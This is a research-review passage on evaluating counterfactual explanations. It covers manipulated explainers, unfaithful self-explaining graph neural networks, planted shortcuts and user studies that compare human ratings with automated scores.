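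In one example, adding half a year to a male loan applicant's age has this effect. On data about crime in American communities, the average distance to a counterfactual was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the other group, so the model looked fair. After the small change, the distance for the other group fell to 1.8. The manipulated model's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. Across the other explainers and a credit dataset, the change reduced the distance to the better outcome by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5.

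The auditor's counterfactuals all flip the prediction, so the flip rate doesn't reveal a problem. Checking realism doesn't help much either. Slack and colleagues used a local outlier factor and found the counterfactuals only slightly less realistic than those from an ordinary model.

The trick works because these explainers improve a candidate step by step and can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. A much closer counterfactual existed, but the search did not reach it from the usual starting point. What fails is the claim that the returned edit is the smallest one. Slack and colleagues accordingly call for explainers that can guarantee the best solution, and they tested three simpler defences:

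- **Start the search from a randomly altered copy of the input.** For Wachter and colleagues' method on the crime data, this cut the hidden advantage to a factor of 1.2, but the model's accuracy was only 75.3%.
- **Let the search change fewer features.** As they removed features from the search, the manipulation stopped working, with little effect on accuracy.
- **Require a smaller model.** A network with a quarter of the parameters had a much smaller hidden advantage, but its accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%.

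### Explanations unrelated to the prediction

Some GNNs produce their own explanations. An extractor selects part of the graph, and a classifier makes the prediction from that part alone. This design seems to guarantee that the selected part is the reason for the prediction.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small, realistic flip doesn't reveal what the model relies on. In one of the paper's datasets, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and its label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. The extractor, which selects the explanation, can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to translate violet and green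 into the two labels. The predictions are perfect, even though the explanation leaves out all the red and blue nodes that determined them.

Three network designs were trained on four datasets to give meaningless explanations, with punctuation marks chosen for sentences and background pixels for digits. Accuracy generally stayed close to that of normally trained networks and rose in a few cases. In 11 of the 12 combinations of design and dataset, the explanations matched the chosen ones with an F1 score of at least 92%.

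The green and violet nodes are a hard case for scoring by flips and edits. On this dataset, erasing the explanation changed the prediction for 73% to 85% of graphs, depending on the design, presumably because the extractor had lost the node it used as a signal. If a graph has five more blue nodes than red ones, changing its true label takes five deletions, but erasing the violet node alone may flip the prediction. A preference for few edits would therefore favour the violet node. The edit shows that the network relies on this node to pass on its answer, but a reader would probably mistake the node for evidence.

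Sufficiency tests keep the explanation and alter the rest of the graph, which should not change the prediction if the explanation is sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues allowed each test up to 50 alterations per graph and counted how many of the meaningless explanations it rejected. A test that replaces the rest of the graph with that of another graph rejected at most 3% on the coloured nodes but 99% on molecules. A test that deletes random edges rejected at most 11% on the coloured nodes, where the label depends on node counts and not on edges.

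Their answer is the extension sufficiency test (EST). For a graph G with explanation R, it looks for the largest change in the prediction f among all graphs between the two:

EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here d measures the difference between two predictions. EST amounts to a counterfactual search that may delete anything except the explanation. For a graph with more blue nodes than red ones, it can keep the violet node and delete blue nodes until the prediction flips, which shows that the violet node is not a sufficient explanation.

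EST rejected 48% to 62% of the meaningless explanations for coloured nodes and sentences, and at least 94% for molecules and digits. The share for coloured nodes rose to about 65% with more alterations. EST can also reject a good explanation, because a graph with parts missing may be so unusual that the prediction changes for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk to miss fewer bad explanations.

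EST also cannot penalise an explanation for including too much. One normally trained network returned the entire graph as its explanation for every sentence, and EST rejected none of them. Edit counts are useful here because they penalise this excess.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025), found that tests which erase the explanation can also fail to detect such excess. If erasing two relevant edges changes the prediction, erasing them along with 50 irrelevant ones will too. The researchers proposed deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead, so that irrelevant edges lower the chance of deleting a relevant one. When they enlarged one network's explanations from 30% to 90% of the graph, the new score fell from 54 to 34, while an existing score rose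 from 18 to 21.

### Planting a dependence and looking for it

A planted motif provides a known cause of the labels. Researchers can also make the model depend on a known shortcut, by training it on data where the shortcut is easily learned, and then check whether explanations reveal it.

Zhao and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, did this with the MixMotif dataset. Each graph consists of a motif, which determines the label, and a larger base graph. A mix ratio controls how strongly each motif is associated with one type of base graph. The network has to recognise the motif when the pairing is random, but it can get most labels right from the base graph when the association is strong.

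A longer version of the study, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023), reports how well explanations matched the motif. The researchers' own explainer had a ROC AUC of 0.795 for a network trained without the bias and 0.266 for one trained with it. In the biased network, it therefore mostly ranked the base graph above the motif, as it should if the network relies on the base graph. PGExplainer did not expose the bias. An ordinary motif benchmark would have scored the researchers' explainer poorly on the biased network and given a higher score to an explainer that ranked the motif above the base graph.

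SPMotif, one of the datasets in *TopInG* (2025), has a deliberate correlation between motifs and base graphs, but its ground-truth explanation is always the motif. This makes sense for a method that tries to train networks to ignore the base graph. However, it would unfairly penalize an explainer for correctly describing a network that still relies on the base graph. SPMotif pairs motifs and base graphs at random in its test data, so an evaluator can at least check whether the network has come to depend on the correlation.

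Several parts of a graph can lead to the same prediction, so Zhao and colleagues' explainer checks the prediction and also requires the selected part to produce internal values in the network similar to those of the whole graph. They motivate this with a film review about a "date-night diversion" that "will definitely win some hearts" but won't win any academy awards. GNNExplainer attributed the network's positive prediction to "definitely win some hearts" in one run and to "win academy awards" in another. Because the task was to preserve the prediction, the output gave no basis for choosing between them. Counterfactual explainers that check only whether the prediction flips have the same ambiguity.

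For images, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that explainers concentrate too much on image quality and small changes. They prefer three older requirements, first written for expert systems:

- **Fidelity:** the edit is plausible and the model responds to it strongly, rather than through some local quirk.
- **Understandability:** the edit changes few meaningful features. For a face on the border between smiling and serious, a clear change to the mouth is better than a faint change to many pixels, even if the faint change is smaller.
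- **Sufficiency:** the explainer returns several different counterfactuals, so that a person can see more than one factor at work.

Bender and colleagues point out that even realistic edits can be adversarial, because a classifier can respond oddly to small changes in realistic images. To check for this, they train a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and count how many of the edits also flip the second network's prediction.

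The researchers also planted shortcuts. In one dataset of face photographs, they added a mark resembling a copyright tag so that it correlated with smiling. In another dataset, all the malignant tissue samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from a different hospital. A simulated user who knew the correct features used the counterfactuals to propose corrections to the training data. The researchers then retrained the model and measured the gain, which is the percentage of its original errors on shortcut-free data that retraining eliminated.

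| Explainer | Faces: flip rate | Faces: flips that carry over | Faces: gain | Tissue: flip rate | Tissue: flips that carry over | Tissue: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0% |

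On the tissue data, DiME flipped the model's predictions most often, but using its counterfactuals made the model slightly worse. SCE, the researchers' own explainer, flipped predictions least often and improved the model most. All four explainers use a generative model to keep their images realistic, so realism was not enough to make the flips useful.

SCE has an advantage in the carry-over test because it searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier and the test uses another imitation. Freiesleben warns that searching on a substitute model can produce misleading explanations if the substitute differs from the original. The gain measured on the retrained model is better evidence, because that model's errors do not depend on either imitation.

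The experiments also support realism. On an artificial dataset of grey squares, where the classifier had learned to use the background instead of the square, SCE achieved a gain of 93.4%. Without the generative model that kept its edits realistic, the gain fell to 32.8%, and only 41.4% of its flips carried over. Removing the preference for sparse edits reduced the gain less, to 68.7%. Realism can therefore help an explainer find a real dependence, though it can also hide one that the generative model cannot draw.

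### From planted shortcuts to ordinary models

A failure in these tests is easier to interpret than a success. If an explainer can't reveal a copyright tag that the classifier clearly uses, there is little reason to trust it on an unfamiliar model. But researchers choose shortcuts that are strong and easy to name. A model trained on ordinary data may depend weakly on many features, and an explainer that finds the tag could miss all of them.

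Bender and colleagues also knew where to look, since they had masks that marked the position of every tag, and their simulated user had information on which features were correct. Without such information, a doctor looking at counterfactual tissue images might not recognise that an edit had changed the traces left by a particular hospital's equipment.

Planting a correlation doesn't guarantee that the model uses it for every input. A network trained on MixMotif could use the base graph when it is distinctive and the motif otherwise. Poor accuracy on randomly paired graphs would show that the network depends on the base graph overall. But an explanation concerns one prediction, and for some graphs the motif may still be the correct explanation. The evaluator can check this by swapping the base graph while keeping the motif. Removing the planted hints in *Would this change your answer?* is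 a similar check for language models.

The behaviour of one network also does not predict that of another. Azzolin and colleagues also trained their self-explaining GNNs without manipulation, and meaningless explanations sometimes appeared anyway. For two designs trained on the same images of handwritten digits, EST rejected 99.5% of the explanations from one, which highlighted background pixels, and 2.4% of those from the other, which highlighted the digit.

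## Whether the scores match what people find useful

Researchers defend few edits and realism partly by arguing that they help people understand an explanation. For example, *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing explainers that advise people on how to change a decision, prefers changes to few features because they are "cognitively and operationally simpler". Most developers of counterfactual methods also claim that people will find their counterfactuals plausible. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) say in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that most of these claims rest on intuition. Researchers can test such claims on people.

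Few researchers check whether the scores match what people find useful. A 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues, cited in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024), found that only 21% of 100 studies of counterfactual methods included a user evaluation, and 7% used one to compare different methods.

Newer counts cover explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. *Position* (2026) reports that 11% of papers include user studies, while 56% claim to evaluate faithfulness. The first count used search terms to narrow the papers to 253 candidates, so it may have missed some studies. The second left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Neither count shows whether the 21% for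 counterfactual methods has risen.

### Ratings compared with automated scores

The most direct test comes from Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. They trained classifiers on three tabular datasets: mushrooms (edible or poisonous), obesity (seven levels) and heart disease (present or absent). They generated counterfactuals with an explainer that searches near typical examples of the new class, then selected 85 for the study.

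The analysis covers 167 people recruited online. Each person rated 12 counterfactuals, and about 24 people rated each counterfactual. They saw the original and edited inputs side by side, with the changes highlighted, and answered five questions: whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers ran from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"). People who answered one question favourably tended to answer the others favourably, so Liedeker and colleagues also averaged all five into a combined rating.

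They compared the ratings with seven automated scores. Two were the number of edits and the distance from the original input. Three measured plausibility: the distance to the five nearest training examples, the probability of the new class according to both the original model and a second one (the oracle score), and how much closer the edited input was to the new class than to any other (the trust score). The last two were diversity, which is high when the changed features are unrelated, and completeness, the share of the model's most important features that the edits covered, weighted by importance.

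| Explanations | Main correlations with the ratings |
|---|---|
| All 85 | 0.31 for the trust score; between −0.1 and 0.1 for the other six |
| Mushrooms (30) | −0.38 to −0.64 for edit count, distance, distance to training examples and diversity |
| Obesity (30) | 0.37 to 0.52 for diversity, trust score and completeness |
| Heart disease (25) | None statistically significant |

Even the trust score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the combined rating. Opposite preferences in different datasets can cancel out, so the near-zero correlation for edit count across all 85 explanations doesn't prove that people are indifferent to the number of edits.

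It is also unclear which explanations people preferred. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. This would follow if higher ratings were better, but on their answer scale lower ratings were better, and they don't mention reversing it. The average ratings they report don't seem to be reversed. If they were, understandability would be the worst-rated quality, since it has the lowest average (1.87). If the correlations also use unreversed ratings, people preferred more changes for mushrooms. The strength of the correlations is the same either way.

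Liedeker and colleagues also tested whether several scores together could predict the ratings. They tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of statistical model. Most predictions were worse than guessing the average rating every time. The best combination for predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations used three scores and explained 33% of the variation. Adding more scores made the predictions worse.

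This is weak evidence against combining scores, because a model with seven inputs can easily fit noise in a sample of only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset. Within each dataset, the study had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.5. Any of the scores is therefore unlikely to be a close substitute for human ratings, but a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. All 85 counterfactuals flipped the prediction and came from one explainer, so the study can't show how people would rate counterfactuals that fail to flip it or the less realistic output of other explainers.

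### Do people prefer few edits?

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between counterfactuals instead of rating them. They showed 20 crowd workers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two sets of changes that would get the loan approved. The workers chose the option closer to the original application about 63% of the time and the one with fewer changed features about 69% of the time.

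Random choices would give 50%, so the workers somewhat preferred fewer and smaller changes. But the researchers picked pairs where the closer option was worse on a second measure, which weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. The percentages might differ for ordinary pairs.

The workers often disagreed with those weights and with one another. One would have preferred moving from a private-sector job to a government job over borrowing less. Two workers ranked the five features by how willing they were to change them. One put credit score next to the loan amount, while the other put it at the opposite end of the list. Some workers chose an option only because the alternative required an implausibly large change.

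In a second study, with 41 participants, Choudhury and colleagues estimated each participant's personal weights and limits on how much change they would accept. A model using both predicted 84% of choices. An edit count can't capture these differences between participants because it counts every changed feature equally. However, participants were choosing what they would be willing to do, so their choices don't show which explanation taught them more about the classifier.

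CounterEval, a set of ratings collected by Domnich, Välja and colleagues, covers more qualities. The researchers showed 206 people 30 scenarios based on the output of counterfactual explainers, and had altered some scenarios to include particularly good and bad explanations. In one scenario, a 31-year-old divorced woman with a high-school education works 20 hours a week, and the explanation is that she would earn an above-average salary if she had a bachelor's degree. The researchers excluded 10 people for careless answers, which left ratings from 196.

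Each person rated every scenario on eight criteria: overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity. Trust meant believing that the changes would bring about the desired outcome. Complexity ratings ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex) and averaged −0.26, so people found the explanations slightly too simple on the whole.

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed which criteria best predicted satisfaction. Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors. With the other ratings held constant, one extra point on either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction on a six-point scale, compared with 0.17 for completeness, the next strongest. Together, the seven criteria accounted for about 76% of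 the variation in satisfaction. Some of this is probably due to a general impression of each scenario, since the same person rated satisfaction and all seven criteria at the same time.

According to the 2025 analysis, complexity is largely independent of the other qualities, so more detail need not reduce satisfaction. This is only partly justified, because zero was the best rating for complexity, and explanations rated far too simple or far too complex tended to have low satisfaction. A linear analysis can miss this pattern because the rise in satisfaction below zero and the fall above it cancel out. The ratings are more consistent with people preferring moderate detail than with their being indifferent to it.

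Other research also counts against always preferring the shortest explanation. Domnich and colleagues cite experiments by Zemla and colleagues in which people judging explanations of everyday events preferred those with several causes to those with only one. They also cite a survey in which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes. The kind of edit also matters. In two experiments by Warren and colleagues, with over 330 participants, people found counterfactuals easier to interpret when they changed only categorical features than when they changed both categorical and numerical ones.

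### Predicting the ratings with language models

User studies are slow and expensive, so in 2024 Domnich and colleagues tested whether language models could predict people's ratings. The models classified the average rating of a scenario on each criterion as low, medium or high. GPT-4 was right 63% of the time without training on the ratings, and Llama 3 70B was right 85% of the time after training on them.

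That test was easier than it looks, because the models' training data included the same scenarios with ratings for other criteria, and most of the criteria are correlated. On six scenarios that were not in its training data, the trained Llama model scored 81%. It scored 88% on satisfaction, but 67% on feasibility and 50% on trust, the two criteria most closely tied to satisfaction. These percentages are very rough because each criterion was tested on only six scenarios. Newer models may do better.

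The researchers also trained the model on individual participants' answers. It predicted 87% to 90% of the ratings for three of the four participants they selected, but only 66% for the fourth.

Domnich and colleagues warn that developers might optimise explanations to get high ratings from the language model rather than to be useful to people. Another limitation is that the language model receives a description of the original and edited inputs but has no access to the classifier, so it may correctly rate a suggested change as believable to people even if that change would not flip the prediction.

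### Counterfactuals made by people

Delaney and colleagues took a different approach and asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They distinguish three things that researchers mean when they call a counterfactual plausible:

- **Proximity:** it is close to the original input.
- **Representativeness:** it fits the distribution of real data (the usual sense).
- **Prototypicality:** it resembles the most typical examples of the new class.

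An input can satisfy one of these criteria and fail another. For example, if changing one pixel in an image of a 5 makes the network classify it as a 3, the changed image is close to the original but is not a typical 3.

The researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.93% accuracy and took 50 images that it had misclassified. They gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing tool and told them, for example, that the program had labelled a 5 as a 3. The students had to edit the image to help the program label it correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. A pilot with five more people used 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

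Delaney and colleagues then ran four explainers on the same images: the method of Wachter and colleagues, CEM-PN, VLK and REVISE. On the digits, people made significantly larger edits than every explainer except REVISE. The students told to edit as little as possible made smaller changes than the others, but larger ones than the explainers designed to make small edits. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew rotor blades, while the explainers made barely visible changes to a few pixels.

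The edited images are also a useful check on the measures of realism, because a digit that people have deliberately made clearer should count as realistic. These are some of the results for the digits:

| Source of the edit | Network's confidence (higher is better) | IM1 (lower is better) | Local outlier score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
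| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 |

The confidence is an average over repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. People's edits scored best and REVISE's worst on both this measure and IM1. But REVISE's edits scored far better than all the others on the local outlier score, which gives some reason to distrust that score for images. People's edits also came closest to typical examples of the correct class, judged by how similarly the network responded to them.

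The study does not show how large a good edit should be. The students couldn't run the network while drawing, so they couldn't tell when they had changed enough. A cautious person would keep going until the digit was unmistakable. A pen stroke also changes many pixels, even when it adds only one meaningful feature, such as a rotor blade. The human edits may have been quite sparse if counted in meaningful features.

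For each image, the researchers also averaged everyone's edits into one image before comparing it with the explainers' output. Averaging tends to remove individual quirks, so this could make the human edits look more typical than most of the individual drawings were.

Like planted motifs, human-made counterfactuals reflect what people expect the network to use, so an explainer that correctly revealed the network's reliance on something unexpected would score poorly against them. The drawings that Delaney and colleagues call "ground truth" show how people explain misclassifications, not how the network made them.

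### Learning from close or realistic counterfactuals

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) measured what people could do after seeing counterfactuals. Participants played an online game, the Alien Zoo, in which they fed a group of aliens by choosing how many leaves of each of five plants to give them. The group grew or shrank depending on how good the diet was. Players did not know that growth depended on the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

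The game had 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw which diets would have produced better results. One group received the closest counterfactuals, and the other received counterfactuals restricted to diets in the model's training data, which the researchers call computationally plausible. They recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 74 who passed their checks for attention and effort, 40 in the first group and 34 in the second.

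Kuhl and colleagues found that the group given the closest counterfactuals did better as the game went on than the group given plausible ones, and had significantly more aliens in each of the last two rounds. They had expected the plausible counterfactuals to be more helpful. Both groups rated the explanations as about equally helpful and usable, so ratings alone would not have revealed the difference.

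The researchers suggest that the players didn't know what a normal alien diet was, so a counterfactual from the training data seemed no more natural to them than any other. They may have judged plausibility by similarity to their own last choice, which favours the closest counterfactuals. Larger differences may also have been harder to take in. Seeing how narrowly they had missed a better result may also have motivated them to improve.

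A simpler explanation is how Kuhl and colleagues made the data. They trained the model on a random sample of a dataset that contained every possible diet equally often, so diets in the sample were no more typical than those outside it. Restricting the counterfactuals to the sample made them less similar to the players' choices without making them more realistic in any useful sense. The result is good evidence that unnecessary distance can hurt learning, but it provides little evidence about realism where features depend on each other, as age and education do.

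Players could also build a larger group of aliens without understanding the rule, by copying the suggested diets. When asked which plants mattered, the group with the closest counterfactuals classified 2.85 of the five plants correctly on average, compared with 3.21 for the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and it is no evidence that the more successful players understood the rule better.

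### Liking an explanation and predicting the model

One defense of automated scores is that human ratings measure the wrong thing, since people can be satisfied with a false explanation or dislike a true one. For example, the CounterEval criteria should lead people to rate a counterfactual that changes only an applicant's gender as infeasible and unfair, even when it reveals discrimination.

The people in these rating studies could not check what the model relied on, so their ratings are not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis, argues that researchers should involve users only after showing that an explanation method is connected to the network's real decision process. Otherwise, the explanations can mislead people into trusting the network too much.

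The claim that few edits or greater realism make explanations easier to understand needs evidence from people, whatever we can learn about the model from the scores. Showing people some explanations and then asking them to predict the model's output on new inputs is a better test than asking them to rate the explanations.

Results from prediction tests are mixed and often differ from the ratings. In a study by Warren and colleagues that Delaney and colleagues review, people used a simulated app that gave advice about drinking and driving. Those who saw counterfactuals predicted the app's decisions better than those who saw causal explanations or no explanation. Wang and Yin also found that counterfactuals improved people's predictions but did not reliably improve their confidence or trust in the model.

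Van der Waa and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactuals raised users' satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve their predictions. Users also followed the app's advice when it was wrong, which is a serious risk if an explanation mainly makes a system more likeable.

*ACTER* (2024) reports a similar gap for agents that learn behaviour from rewards. Its counterfactuals show how different earlier actions could have prevented a failure. Users rated these explanations better on every measure, including usefulness and trustworthiness, than explanations they could not act on, but were no better at identifying or correcting the failures with them.

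These experiments mostly compare counterfactuals with other explanations or with none. They do not vary the number of edits while holding realism fixed, or the reverse, so they can't show how much either property contributes to understanding. They also use tables, images and games rather than the citation networks and molecules on which researchers test most GNN explainers. Their findings about edits such as an extra year of education may not apply to edits such as an extra edge in a graph.

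Prediction tests are also imperfect, because people can predict a model correctly for the wrong reason. Someone who believes the imagined loan network counts connections, when it uses neighbours' incomes, would still predict most of its decisions correctly. The test can detect this mistake only if it includes cases where the two rules give different decisions, such as Alice adding a fourth connection to someone with a modest income.
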